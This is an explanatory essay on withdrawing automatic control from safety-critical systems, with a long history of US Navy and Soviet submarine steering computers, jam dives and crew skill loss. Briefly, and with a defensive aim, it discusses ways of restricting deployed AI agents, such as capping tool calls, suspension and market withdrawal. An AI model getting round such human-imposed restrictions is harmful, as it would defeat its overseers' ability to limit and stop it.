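# Withdrawing automatic control from safety-critical systems after rare, fast failures

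## Automatic control, fast failures and the ways control is taken back

Automatic control means that a device measures a process and acts on it without a person approving each action. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, the computers that drive metro trains, and AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, files and networks). In normal operation, these systems often do better than people because they hold a course or temperature more closely and are not affected by boredom. But operators and regulators have taken control back from several of them because of a failure that was rare, severe and too fast for anyone to stop. Withdrawal here means any deliberate reduction in what an automatic system may do, from requiring a person to approve each action to shutting the system down.

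### The control loop

An immersion heater, the electric element that warms a tank of water in many British homes, has the same basic parts as a much larger control system. A sensor measures the temperature of the water. A controller compares the measurement with the setting, say 60°C. An actuator, the part that acts on the process, switches the current to the element on or off. As the water warms or cools, the sensor registers the change and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call this a control loop. In an immersion heater, a single component, the thermostat, serves as sensor, controller and actuator.

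A control loop depends on accurate measurement. If the sensor reads 40°C when the water is at 90°C, a controller that is working perfectly will keep heating the water. The heater will also stay on if its switch contacts stick shut. In either case the water keeps getting hotter, and something or someone outside the loop has to intervene.

Until 2004, according to the trade magazine Building, immersion heaters came with only a thermostat. If it failed, the overheated water would eventually warm the cold-water cistern as well, and the householder would notice. From April 2004, members of the manufacturers' association supplied only heaters with a built-in cut-out, which acts when the water reaches 98°C after the thermostat has failed.

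Many older heaters stayed in use. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warned householders about them in *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems* (2008), after two fatal incidents in four years in which near-boiling water poured through bedroom ceilings onto people asleep below. The regulator expected such accidents to remain extremely rare, because an overheating cylinder normally gives warning through bubbling noises, steam in the roof space or hot water from a cold tap. It blamed the two incidents primarily on plastic cisterns that were not supported under their whole base, so the thermostat was only partly responsible. Its remedies included an independent cut-out, which leaves the thermostat in control and adds a second device to guard against overheating. The Electrical Safety Council (2008) gave the same advice after a tank collapsed in one family's home.

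### Steering a process and stopping it

The cut-out is a protection system, a separate automatic system whose only task is to stop or shut down a process when it crosses a limit. The thermostat controls the water temperature all day, while the cut-out does nothing for years and then cuts the current, perhaps only once.

Nuclear engineers separate control from protection especially strictly. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), control systems keep the plant within its operating ranges, while the protection system detects unsafe conditions and starts safety actions automatically. The protection system must be able to override unsafe actions of the control system. Its safety actions also latch, so once started they run to completion even if the condition that triggered them has gone away, and the equipment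 returns to normal only when an operator deliberately resets it. Household devices work in much the same way. A thermostat resets itself many times a day, but the cut-outs that HSE described must be reset by hand or replaced.

The two systems also have to be separate to guard against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many units, or all the backups, at once. Suppose two safety channels each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures come from a fault that the channels share, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Software makes common-cause failure more likely because, as the IAEA warns, an undetected error can be in every copy of the same program.

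Stopping a system helps only if the stopped state is safe, as it is for a heater but not for an aircraft in flight. Some plants can be stopped safely only if other equipment keeps running. HSE's *Control systems*, a technical guide for sites with major hazards, distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep running and so needs its own pumps and electricity. Unnecessary shutdowns also strain equipment and lose production, and operators who see too many false alarms may start to disregard real ones.

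The effect of switching off an automatic system depends on whether it controls the process or protects against failures of control. A plant can disconnect its control system and have people run the process while its protection stays fully automatic. Disconnecting the protection system removes the safeguard that would stop the process if control failed, whether people or automation were in charge.

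### How long a person has

Where no protection system can stop a failure, rescue depends on a person, and the person depends on time. The process industries call the available interval process safety time. EEMUA's *process safety time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. A plainer name is time to harm: the time from the start of a failure to damage that cannot be undone. Against it stands the time to intervene, which a person needs to notice the failure, understand it and act effectively. Human rescue is possible only if

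time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm.

"Act" here ends when the process has started to reverse. An operator who reaches the right valve is too late if the pressure will keep rising for another minute and the vessel will fail in thirty seconds.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, show how engineers estimate the right-hand side. They take the gap between the alarm setting and the value at which the equipment may fail, and divide it by the rate at which the process is moving:

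time available after the alarm = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change.

One of their cases is a gas compressor in a chemical plant. The gas normally leaves it at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. The 40 degrees between the alarm and the limit give an operator twenty minutes only if the temperature rises by no more than 2 degrees a minute. Real processes rarely move at a steady rate, so the two engineers checked their estimates by simulating the compressor, a column whose pressure climbed after a valve shut, and a vessel that was running empty. In all three, the time available fell well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection.

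Their formula measures time from the alarm, while the EEMUA definition measures it from the failure. As the compressor gas climbs from 62 to 80 degrees, the failure is already under way but nobody has heard an alarm, so under the EEMUA definition those minutes are part of the time to notice.

Nuclear designers also allow for slow human responses. The IAEA advises that new plants should need no operator action during the first 30 minutes of the accidents they are built to withstand. Such figures apply to control-room staff, who must work out from displays what a large plant is doing. A driver with a foot over the brake needs far less time, so no single number suits every field. Whether an operator has enough time is also a matter of probability, because the time needed and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has therefore funded work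 on estimating the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available. Its method for analysing human error also adds a step for coordination between teams, which the simple sum leaves out.

Even with enough time, an operator may fail to prevent an accident. For a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It accepts a rate of one in a hundred only where the alarms, instructions and training have been prepared with exceptional care. White reports in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* that a disproportionate share of process accidents involved a required action that went wrong or came too late.

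Good automation can make this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how people under its influence watch both the system and the task less closely. Their examples include Tesla's then president, who tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was busy with emails and calls. He knew the product as well as anybody. A machine that almost never fails gives its supervisor almost no reason to look, so the time to notice is likely to grow as the ordinary record improves. (Operators may also lose the skill to take over, which lengthens the other two terms.)

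### The average and the worst failure

Average reliability is how often a system works, or its mean error or accident rate, in ordinary operation. It doesn't measure how severe the worst failure is, so a system can be excellent on one and terrible on the other.

Two controllers might each regulate the steam valve on a pressure vessel and fail once in 10,000 hours. When the first one fails, the valve stays where it was, an alarm sounds, and the pressure starts to drift. The pressure would take forty minutes to reach the vessel's limit, so an operator has time to close the valve. When the second one fails, it drives the valve fully open and the vessel bursts in fifteen seconds. If the second controller also holds the pressure twice as steadily on a normal day, it will look better in every comparison of average performance, even though its failure can kill someone.

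Even fifty thousand hours without trouble would not reveal the difference, because a clean record is evidence about how often a controller fails but contains hardly any information about how it fails. Learning that requires someone to examine the design and work out what happens when each part breaks. Designers have some choice in how a controller fails. The IAEA asks that a control system that loses power either switch smoothly to standby equipment or freeze its actuators, sound an alarm and hand over to the operator, which is roughly how the first controller fails.

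Aviation regulators built the distinction into their rules. The FAA's *AC 25 1309 1A*, a circular from the US aviation authority, describes an inverse relationship between the probability of each failure condition and its severity. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the figures from European rules for aircraft that take off vertically: in the stricter category a catastrophic failure may occur at a rate of one in a billion, while a minor one may occur at one in a thousand. The permitted rates differ by a factor of a million, so a single reliability figure for the whole aircraft would tell a certifier very little. (How large a rare loss must be to outweigh a better average is a separate calculation.)

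### Forms of withdrawal

People who have lost confidence in an automatic system can do several things short of scrapping it. In rough order of severity:

1. Human approval for each action. The system works out what to do, and nothing happens until a person accepts it.
2. An authority limit, which is a cap on how far or how often the system may move a control.
3. Restriction to easy conditions, such as low speed, good weather or tasks where a mistake costs little.
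4. Temporary suspension until a repair or a review is complete.
5. Disconnection. The equipment may stay in place, but it no longer acts on the process and nobody has set a date for its return.
6. Prohibition, where a rule forbids the use of the system altogether.

Proposals for AI include the same ladder of restrictions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer could do about a model that proves dangerous after release, including capping how many calls to outside software it may make in a given time, limiting its freedom to set itself new goals, banning high-stakes uses, suspending it until independent reviewers approve its return, and removing it from the market. The paper also suggests that some restrictions should trigger automatically where a failure moves fast. This applies the time condition to the withdrawal itself, since a failure that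 takes a minute would be over before a committee could meet.

The order is only rough. Requiring approval for each action effectively disconnects a controller that makes twenty corrections a second, even though it seems the mildest step because the system keeps its full range of actions. With slower systems, the danger is that a person who has approved a thousand sound proposals may approve the next one without reading it. Kahn and colleagues conclude from their cases that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

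Some withdrawals also apply to individual users. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars with its Autosteer function and sent them a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The US road safety regulator began investigating the update four months later.

Whatever form a withdrawal takes, the people, skills and equipment that take over are the manual fallback, and their quality largely determines how disruptive the withdrawal is. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early AI models that their makers withdrew, Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days. Few other products depended on either model by then. The researchers worry that companies will hesitate longer once a model is built into many other people's systems, some of which may have no fallback.

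Some withdrawals follow an accident. Others follow a near miss, where the system failed but luck or quick action prevented the damage. Still others follow a failure that engineers or commanders only feared, because an analysis or a simulation showed that it could happen. Acting on such a fear can be reasonable, since waiting for proof may mean waiting for deaths. But the decision is then evidence of what people believed about the risk, not evidence that the system failed as they feared. People retelling these cases can easily turn a precaution into a near miss. Each case, from submarines to AI agents, should therefore first be identified as an accident, a near miss or a feared failure.

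## Submarine steering in the US Navy, from Albacore to Los Angeles

In 1977 the US Navy sent a new nuclear submarine, USS *Los Angeles*, to the Mediterranean with a computer that held her depth and course more closely than her crew could. The Navy afterwards disconnected the computer for fear of a failure. An experimental submarine, USS *Albacore*, had done well under automatic control twenty years earlier. Accounts of the two systems by officers and engineers record no accident that either one caused. But a steering fault can take a fast submarine deep enough to crush its hull in about half a minute, whether a person or a computer has the controls.

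### Planes, rudder and speed

A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces. The crew keep that balance by shifting and pumping water ballast, and they steer with hinged fins that work much like an aircraft's tail. The stern planes, horizontal fins close to the propeller, tilt the boat. When they push the stern up, the bow points down and the propeller drives the boat deeper. A second pair of planes, on the bow or on the sail (the tower that houses the periscopes and masts), raises or lowers the front of the boat. The rudder turns the boat left or right.

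In older British boats, the rudder, forward planes and stern planes each had their own operator. According to Pearson's *Submarine Control Systems* (1984), the helmsman kept the course, the fore planesman kept the depth, and the after planesman watched the "bubble", which showed the boat's angle. The forward planes do most to control depth at low speed. At high speed, they are mainly useful for correcting the boat's angle if the stern planes fail.

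The force on a plane at a given angle grows with the square of the boat's speed. At 25 knots it is twenty-five times what it is at 5 knots, and a boat tilted at a given angle also climbs or descends five times as fast. Crews in the Second World War rarely had to worry about this, because their boats usually moved at less than 5 knots when submerged. Gruner and Payne, a wartime submarine captain and an aeronautical engineer, wrote in 1992 that if a crew lost control of the boat's angle ("lost the bubble") while going deeper, an alert diving officer, who supervised the planesmen, could soon regain control by reversing the propellers and blowing water out of the tanks.

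### The jam dive

In a jam dive the stern planes stick in the position that drives the boat down. The boat then loses depth at a rate of

speed × sine of the down angle.

At 25 knots, which is 12.9 metres a second, and 30 degrees down, that comes to about 6.4 metres a second. If the boat has 200 metres of water between it and the depth at which its hull fails, the margin lasts about 31 seconds. Other speeds and angles give very different answers:

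| Speed | Down angle | Depth lost per second | Time to lose 200 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 knots | 30° | 1.3 m | 156 s |
| 25 knots | 10° | 2.2 m | 90 s |
| 25 knots | 30° | 6.4 m | 31 s |
| 25 knots | 50° | 9.9 m | 20 s |

This is idealised, because a real boat takes time to tilt and may slow down as it does. But a hull of several thousand tons keeps sinking for a while after the crew respond correctly, so they need to act well before the 31 seconds are up. If they took ten seconds to notice the angle, work out that the planes had stuck and give the order, the boat would descend 64 of the 200 metres in that time.

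Starting shallower adds little room below the boat. Henry Payne, the engineer mentioned above, put crush depth at only four to six ship lengths in the Naval Submarine League's *Our Subs Fly with One-Half a Wing* (1989). For a boat 110 metres long, that would be 440 to 660 metres below the surface, and a submarine on patrol is already partway down.

To recover, the crew have to get the bow up. McFeely (1995), who served as a torpedoman in American nuclear submarines, explained the methods in *Advantages/disadvantages re*, a newsgroup thread about where to mount the planes. One is to run the propeller hard in reverse. This slows the descent and draws water over the stuck planes from behind, so their angle now pushes the stern down instead of up.

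The crew can also set the forward planes to rise, but how much this helps depends on the planes' location. Bow planes have more leverage on the hull than sail planes, which are much nearer the middle and which McFeely thought practically worthless at high speed. *Los Angeles* and the earlier boats of her class had sail planes. Later boats of the class had bow planes instead, a change he attributed to the need to recover from a stern-plane jam with a full load of missile tubes forward.

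The last resort is an emergency blow, in which high-pressure air drives the water out of the main ballast tanks, the forward group first. The deeper the boat is, the less water a given supply of air can clear. Pearson took the air supply of a 1943 British design, scaled it up for a 5,000-ton submarine, and found that it would clear 360 tons of ballast at 300 feet but only 120 tons at 900 feet. A successful blow is also dangerous, because the boat shoots upwards with no control over what it may hit and can slide back down after surfacing.

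In an account posted online, McFeely describes riding through a jam dive that his crew staged as a test. With the boat at 150 feet and running at top speed, the planesman had to hold the stern planes at full dive for ten seconds before anyone could begin the recovery. By his account, the boat reached 52 degrees down with a 45-degree roll to starboard, every plate in the galley broke, and the propulsion plant nearly failed. This is one sailor's recollection, but it suggests how much can go wrong in ten seconds even when everyone on watch knows what is coming.

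Designers have tried to make a jam less likely or less severe. Some navies fitted retractable stops that limit the angle of the planes at high speed. Pearson wrote that the Royal Navy had not thought these necessary. It relied on spare equipment instead, and its *Swiftsure* class had three power sources and three ways of sending an order to the stern planes. But beyond the hydraulic rams, a single linkage moved the planes, and one break in it could leave the crew unable to control them. The designers made those parts extra strong and arranged for the planes to trail at a small angle if a linkage failed. In peacetime, crews also left the bow planes extended because they would help so much in a jam, although retracting them made the boat quieter and slightly faster.

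Every fault in this list can happen without a computer. A seized ram jams the planes even when a sailor is at the controls. Automatic control adds other ways to get the same result, since a faulty computer, or a working one with a wrong depth reading, might order full dive. It may also remove a few, because planesmen get tired and sometimes push the controls the wrong way.

The record of submarine losses gave officers reason to worry, but it did not make clear which dangers they should worry about. Pearson, who chaired the Royal Navy's working party on submarine safety, counted 97 declared peacetime losses in the century up to 1984. Collisions accounted for 38 per cent, hull openings for 29, and foundering or explosion for 15. The remaining 18 per cent had no known cause, and most of those boats sank in deep water. In the last three decades of that period, almost half of the losses were unexplained.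 Jam dives could explain some of these losses, but so could many other accidents.

### Albacore's automatic pilot

The Navy built *Albacore* (hull number AGSS569) to learn what fast submarines would need. Before she was finished, *Human Engineering Study of the AGSS569 Control Room* (Trabold, Kelley and colleagues, 1952) warned that controls and procedures that satisfied crews on existing boats might become intolerable on faster, deeper ones. On the boats then in service, the planesmen turned large wheels on the side wall of the control room while the helmsman steered from a separate compartment above. The sailors who worked the ballast valves were so far apart that they shouted and used hand signals. The new layout put the helmsman and both planesmen side by side, facing forward, at a station that one, two or three people could operate.

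Jon Boyes, who commanded *Albacore* in the 1950s and later became a vice admiral, described her trials in "Flying the Albacore", which the Naval Submarine League published in April 1987. Her officers first went to Lakehurst to fly Navy airships, which had a similar automatic control system for a single operator. Before each test at sea, the Navy's model basin calculated what the boat would probably do. In one trial she dived at 30 degrees and more than 25 knots, and when she reached a set rate of descent the crew reversed the propulsion or the controls. At times she heeled more than 40 degrees and pointed about 50 degrees down. A boat pointing 50 degrees down at 25 knots would lose nearly 10 metres of depth a second.

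Boyes concluded that *Albacore* performed significantly better with one operator and automatic control than with the standard team of a diving officer, a helmsman and two planesmen. The operator set the controls and could override them. Under automatic control the boat was also often quieter, and its sonar detected some targets at somewhat longer range. In an exercise off Key West, with the heads of the American and British navies aboard, it closed on two destroyers at high speed, fired flares to mark its attacks, and returned to port undetected. During the exercise, Boyes concentrated on the targets while his second-in-command controlled the boat.

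He thought this worked better because it made the boat more predictable. People vary, and the same person varies with fatigue and stress. When three people share the controls and a fourth gives them orders, those variations add up. With a machine that does the same thing each time, the operator knows what the boat will do next.

The trials don't establish how much of the improvement came from automation. Boyes compared an ordinary watch team with single operators who were *Albacore*'s executive officers, whom he had trained for the job and valued highly. His best results came from what he called a very intelligent, alert and well-trained person. Some of the improvement may have come from the officer at the controls and some from having one person there instead of four, and his article contains no measurements that would separate these effects from that of the automation. He was also writing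 thirty years later, as an advocate. Still, the boat repeatedly did manoeuvres under automatic control that would have frightened most crews.

Even Boyes found it hard to counter a fault that had already carried the boat past its boundary of safety. Extra equipment or a human override could deal with a faulty component before that point but not after it, just as a pilot cannot recover an aircraft that is already too low. *Albacore* had special procedures for running near that boundary. When Boyes later commanded a division of nuclear submarines, he tried some single-operator tactics again, but policy and automatic controls less flexible than *Albacore*'s limited him.

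### The snap roll

*Albacore* ran very well in a straight line, but the shape of her hull caused a fault in fast turns. She was one of the first submarines with a smooth, teardrop-like hull, and a tall sail stood on top of it. Payne compared the sail to half a wing, with no other half beneath the hull to balance it.

When a submarine turns, its hull slides a little sideways, so the water strikes the sail at an angle. Because the sail stands high above the centre of the hull, this force rolls the boat, which has little natural tendency to right itself. *The Submarine Stability Problem*, in The Submarine Review, repeats Payne's estimate that at 20 knots the rolling moment on the sail alone can reach several million foot-pounds. The sail also disturbs the swirling water that streams back from the bow, so the stern squats, the bow rises, and the boat slows and sinks. Once the boat has heeled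 over, its rudder also pushes it up or down, and its planes also push it sideways. Submariners called this a snap roll. Payne, who first heard of it in 1959, reported rumours that a 30-degree rudder order at high speed had left *Albacore*'s crew almost hanging upside down from their seat belts.

*The Submarine Stability Problem* reports that *Albacore*'s automatic control had difficulty handling this instability. Over eighteen years the Navy moved her forward planes, rebuilt her tail in an X shape, and added dive brakes and an extra rudder, but she still had some of the problem when she retired in 1972. By then some people doubted whether a submarine should rely on automatic control at all. The article doesn't identify them or give their evidence, and the trouble it describes began in the hull. But an officer who had heard the stories could fairly object that the automatic pilot had been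 least useful in the manoeuvre for which pilots most needed it.

The nuclear submarines that followed had the same type of hull and similar trouble in fast turns. Gruner and Payne wrote that, despite *Albacore*'s good results, the Navy was suspicious of her one-man system and gave these boats the four-man manual team used on earlier, slower submarines, with only limited provision for one-man control. To reduce the danger, it then restricted their turns. Above about 15 knots, procedures allowed only a very few degrees of rudder, and the steering gear itself prevented large rudder angles at high speed. The Navy was therefore willing to have machinery limit what the helmsman could do, even where it did not want to automate his job.

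Those limits reduced manoeuvrability. Payne asked how a submarine confined to wide, gentle turns could avoid a torpedo fired from 2,000 or 3,000 yards away. He and Gruner thought the instability was a reason for more automation, because no diving officer could sense the forces on the hull, work out their combined effect and correct it in time. They proposed a computer that would use readings from pressure sensors all over the hull to move every control surface and counter the forces as they built up. The system existed only on paper and also required a smaller sail. They may have been right that people could not control such a boat through a full-rudder turn, but the Navy had found it simpler to avoid the snap roll by not making such turns.

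### The 1977 trial

*Los Angeles* was the first boat of a large new class. Two accounts in The Submarine Review together describe her automatic system fairly fully. Ken Hart, who had used the system at sea, published the first in July 1988. Alfred Giddings, the Navy's head engineer for the project from 1970 to 1984, added to it in *USS Los Angeles and the Aided Display Control System* (1989).

In the fully automatic mode, the operator entered a course and a depth, limits on how fast the boat could turn or change depth, and a band within which it should stay. To come up to use the periscope, the crew set the depth with a band of one foot either way and allowed a fairly high rate of change. The operator pressed a button when the officer of the deck gave the order. Hart wrote that the boat rose without breaking the surface or hanging below it, then stayed within the one-foot band. He judged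 that the system always outperformed human operators in every respect. It also moved the planes and rudder less than people did, particularly when the crew set a wide band, which made the boat quieter.

In the aided mode the sailors kept their hands on the controls. A point of light moved along the edge of each rudder and plane display to show where the computer would have put that surface, and the operator followed it. The computer used the same calculations in both modes, with an adjustment for the slight delay the planesman added. Giddings explained that the designers included this mode to overcome a widespread reluctance in the Navy to let a computer control a submarine.

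The operator could also set a physical limit on the size of the command sent to any control surface, which is a form of authority limit. On a failure, the system switched to "off" and flashed the message "Take charge of planes". It did the same if anyone moved a control column or wheel by more than a few degrees, so a sailor could take over by steering. Returning to automatic control took several deliberate steps, so nobody could do it by bumping a button. In tests ashore, engineers put the system through a long series of simulated failures and operator mistakes, none of which endangered the simulated ship.

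Of these safeguards, the authority limit lengthened the time to harm the most. If a cap on the planes kept a runaway boat to 10 degrees down instead of 30, the boat would take 90 seconds instead of 31 to use up a 200-metre depth margin at 25 knots. Switching to "off" protects against failures the computer detects, but it would not free a stuck ram. Sailors would also have to take charge of the planes in whatever time was left.

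The Navy ran a formal technical evaluation from 23 April to 7 May 1977 and used the deployment that followed as the operational evaluation. Both produced favourable reports. Their main recommendations were to "spice up" the automatic manoeuvres, which the evaluators found too cautious, and to let the system use more of the boat's capability. Giddings reported that in 185 days of operation the system was down for corrective maintenance for one hour, although it was running on one computer instead of the two in its design. This availability of about 99.98 per cent is remarkable for new equipment at sea, but it measures only the time lost to repairs.

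Giddings and Hart disagreed about training. Hart remembered very little training before the boat sailed, and credited the boat's operations officer with studying the system and putting it to use. Giddings replied that officers had attended a course at the factory and that the boat carried good documentation. Giddings acknowledged that there was no regular school ashore, because the Navy had installed the system only for test and evaluation.

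### What happened to the planesmen

Hart wrote in The Submarine Review that after a period of fully automatic running, the helmsmen and planesmen had lost the skill to control the ship. They had been at their stations the whole time. They regained the skill after a short while, but a jam dive does not leave a crew even that much time.

The crew then tried the aided mode, in which the sailors did all the steering themselves, and their proficiency fell again. Hart said the work had quickly become an exercise in following the computer. This result is more surprising than the first, because it suggests that people can lose competence even while their hands stay on the controls. A planesman who follows a light can move the planes correctly all day without having to judge from the depth and angle what the boat is about to do, as he would need to if the light went out.

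The crew eventually went back to steering by hand for most of each watch. If the helmsman and planesmen did well for the first five hours, they could spend the last hour in automatic. Hart described this as an incentive on every watch to stay good at the job. The crew had therefore cut the system's use to at most a sixth of the time long before it was disconnected in a shipyard. This earlier withdrawal is better documented than the disconnection because a participant explained the reason for it.

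It addressed a real flaw in the safety design. The instruction "Take charge of planes" works only if somebody nearby can do so, and steady use of the automatic mode made that less likely. Hart's evidence is informal (he gave no scores and did not say how many sailors he had watched), but he wanted the Navy to adopt the system, so he had no motive to invent a drawback.

### Why the Navy disconnected it

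After the deployment, *Los Angeles* went into the yard for the usual work that follows a new ship's first voyages, and the Navy disconnected the system there but left it aboard. Neither Hart nor Giddings, who was in a better position to know, gave a reason. In 1988 Hart did not know whether later boats of the class had a similar system.

The most mundane explanation is that the trial was over. The Navy had installed the equipment only for test and evaluation, expecting to approve it later for the whole class. Without that approval, disconnection could have been routine. This explanation fits the facts about the yard, but it does not explain why the Navy did not approve a system that had received two favourable evaluations.

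A debate in The Submarine Review, the quarterly of the Naval Submarine League, produced most of the other explanations. John Leonard opened it in April 1987 with an article that blamed naval culture. He argued that ships were designed around two unwritten rules: officers do not handle the controls, and enlisted sailors both operate and maintain the equipment. Both rules made sense on sailing ships, when steering took muscle and labour was cheap. On a modern submarine, they led to an officer calling out orders from behind the people steering, an arrangement Leonard said would be suicidal in a racing car.

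According to Leonard's figures, watchstanders on a nuclear submarine spent 20 per cent of their working day operating equipment, 19 per cent on maintenance, and the other 61 per cent on supervision, monitoring, record-keeping and similar tasks. He thought a fresh design could cut the crew by a factor of two to four.

Lieutenant Mark Gorenflo rebutted Leonard in the October 1987 issue, and Boyes followed with open questions that leaned towards more automation. Hart took a middle position the following July. He rejected Leonard's plan for the crew as revolutionary but called automatic control long overdue.

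*Albacore* gives Leonard's argument some support. Her second-in-command usually flew the boat, which plainly broke Leonard's first rule, and that arrangement would have been awkward to copy across a fleet in which officers gave orders and sailors turned wheels. Giddings attributed resistance to automation to pride in a craft. He called it a "John Henry" complex, after the steel-driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill by hand, and said that the best planesmen could no more beat a modern control system than John Henry's successors could beat the drill. Leonard and Giddings were both campaigning for automation, though, and people who lose an argument about equipment often attribute their opponents' position to sentiment.

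The physics of submarines gives good reason to fear a rare failure, and Giddings reported a similar concern. He wrote that many submariners accepted automatic control for long, dull passages but believed nobody could rely on it at periscope depth in heavy seas or in any other demanding situation. They were worried about the worst case, but not quite about a jam dive, because a boat that loses control at periscope depth is more likely to break the surface, where an enemy may see it or a ship may hit it, than to sink past crush depth. None of these writers quoted an officer who wanted the system off because it might jam the planes. The Royal Navy's boats were subject to the same physics, yet they had used one-man control with an autopilot since the early 1960s, so the danger alone did not determine the US Navy's choice.

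*US Navy reactors* (Spencer, 1986), a message to an online forum on computer risks, gives the bluntest account of the Navy's distrust of complexity. It claimed that American submariners did not trust automation at all in crucial roles and that their boats had no autopilots. Spencer said the distrust ran so deep that the Navy disliked X-shaped tails because they needed a device to mix the steering commands, even a purely mechanical one. He wrote from outside the Navy, at the University of Toronto, and named no source. His account roughly matches the fleet that Gruner and Payne described, but it is too simple, since the Navy had given *Albacore* both an X-shaped tail and an autopilot, and had tried another autopilot on *Los Angeles*. The message is better evidence of the submariners' reputation than of their reasons for distrusting automation.

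Pearson, who had to certify real boats, stated the worry more carefully. He wrote that an X-shaped tail with four independent mechanisms would leave a crew some control if one of them jammed, but that the added complexity might reduce the reliability it was meant to provide. An engineer could raise the same concern about a steering computer without being hostile to machines.

Years later Giddings suggested a reason other than fear. He interviewed the Russian submarine designer Igor Spassky in 1992, and in his comments for Proceedings' *Let's Talk Typhoon* (1994) he compared diesel crews with nuclear ones. A diesel submarine near the surface draws air for its engines through a mast. If the boat dips, a valve shuts, the engines suck air out of the hull, and everyone aboard gets a sharp pain in the ears. After a few such experiences, diesel crews demanded better, automatic depth-keeping. Nuclear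 crews made no such demand, because a dip merely embarrassed them, or put them in danger if an enemy was near. A new system that did well in evaluations but that few sailors asked for would be easy to drop.

Skill loss among the planesmen is the only drawback that anyone reported seeing on *Los Angeles*. Hart did not treat it as the cause of the Navy's decision against the system. He called it an unsatisfactory by-product, found a routine that dealt with it, and still thought that the Navy was denying its captains a valuable tool. Neither he nor Giddings said whether the people who made the decision had read about the skill loss or cared about it.

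All of this may have been easier because few people remembered *Albacore*. *From the Chairman*, a 1987 editorial in The Submarine Review, observed that an organisation's memory is popularly thought to last only a few years, and suggested that her automatic controls were among the things submariners had forgotten. Giddings had not given up. He saw the trial on *Los Angeles* as a reason for confidence in the new control system the Navy was then planning for its next attack submarine, *Seawolf*.

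## Submarines that kept or regained computer steering

*Seawolf* got the computerised steering Giddings had hoped for. On the next class, *Virginia*, the US Navy went further and removed the mechanical link between the helm and the control surfaces. The Soviet Navy had designed a whole submarine around automation before *Los Angeles* was built. A jam dive was as dangerous to all these boats as it had been to *Los Angeles* in 1977, so whether a navy accepts automatic steering must depend on more than fear of one.

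### The Soviet Alfa class

In the late 1950s, a Leningrad design bureau began work on Project 705, a small, very fast boat for hunting other submarines, which NATO called the Alfa class. The Moscow historian Igor Sutyagin describes the project in the Naval Submarine League's *Alfa Class*. The designers wanted 40 knots from about 1,500 tons and planned to automate every ship-control function, which would allow a crew of 12.

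The boat grew, and its crew rose to 18 after new estimates of the workload, to 27 after a later revision, and to 31 after trials of the first boat. Of the four people added after the trials, three were warrant officers who patrolled the boat, and one was a torpedoman who watched the automatic loading gear and stepped in if it failed badly. The Soviet Navy had put some people back to supervise the machinery, but it still had only one person steering.

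He sat at the front of the control room with two joysticks, and in the most complex situations he could connect all the controls to one of them. An engineer beside him worked the ballast, pumps and compressed air. In an emergency, the engineer could also seal the hatches between compartments from the control room and inspect the unmanned compartments by closed-circuit television.

A display above the helm, called Boksit, continually showed where the boat would end up if the crew immediately used every available means to reverse the current manoeuvre. Before he had to attempt a recovery from a dive, the helmsman could see how much deeper the boat would go during it. That would reduce the time he needed to understand a failure, but not the time the boat needed to respond.

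The Soviet Navy accepted extensive automation in the Alfa, a submarine that gave a human helmsman exceptionally little time to recover from a steep dive. An Alfa could make 41 knots, and at that speed and 30 degrees down it would descend 200 metres in about 19 seconds, against 31 seconds for a boat at 25 knots and the same angle. Sutyagin gives the class's test depth as 400 metres, although Western analysts widely believed it could operate at 700 or even 900.

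### Why the Alfas left service

The Soviet Navy retired the lead boat in 1972, after less than a year in service, because of what Sutyagin calls a serious power plant incident. Most of the others were out of service by 1990.

The reactor used a molten lead-bismuth alloy as coolant, which made it small and powerful for its weight. But the alloy solidifies below 125°C, so the crew or the base had to keep it warm even when the boat was idle. According to Covert Shores' *ALFA Class submarine*, the reactor cannot be restarted once its coolant has frozen, and this happened on the first boat. Russian Warrior, a hobby website, lists reactor failures in four of the seven boats, and according to a University of Plymouth blog, the class was withdrawn because of its reactors. These are weak sources, but they agree with each other and with the better-documented fate of the first boat.

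The boat K-123 also suggests that the reactor was what the Navy most needed to replace. The Navy replaced her liquid-metal reactor with a conventional one cooled by pressurised water, and she stayed in service until 1996, years longer than the rest. One boat proves little, though, especially since the Navy had a reason to keep her after paying for a long refit.

Automation may have contributed in another way. The National Interest's *The Alfa-Class Was Russia's ‘Race Car’ Submarine (With One Special Feature)* argues that automation left too few people aboard to do maintenance and repairs at sea. That would have been a particular handicap on a boat whose reactor could be ruined if it cooled down. But this complaint is about the size of the crew, and none of these writers blames the steering. Soviet designers later used automation developed for Project 705 in the Akula class, which they would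 be unlikely to do if they thought it had made the programme fail.

### Automatic recovery in Soviet boats

In a 1992 interview with Giddings in Proceedings, Igor Spassky, whose bureau designed the Typhoon missile submarines, said his designers had begun about twenty years earlier to fit longer periscopes, better depth instruments and an automatic control system for depth-keeping. Together these kept a boat stable near the surface in sea states up to four or five, or waves of up to about four metres. He was speaking of "our submarines" in general, so he probably meant the Typhoons too.

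Giddings asked what would happen if the stern planes jammed at full dive at high speed. Spassky replied that the automatic control system would take over, blow the ballast tanks, adjust the bow planes and set the best speed. Giddings summed up the American procedure as "back, blow, and pray."

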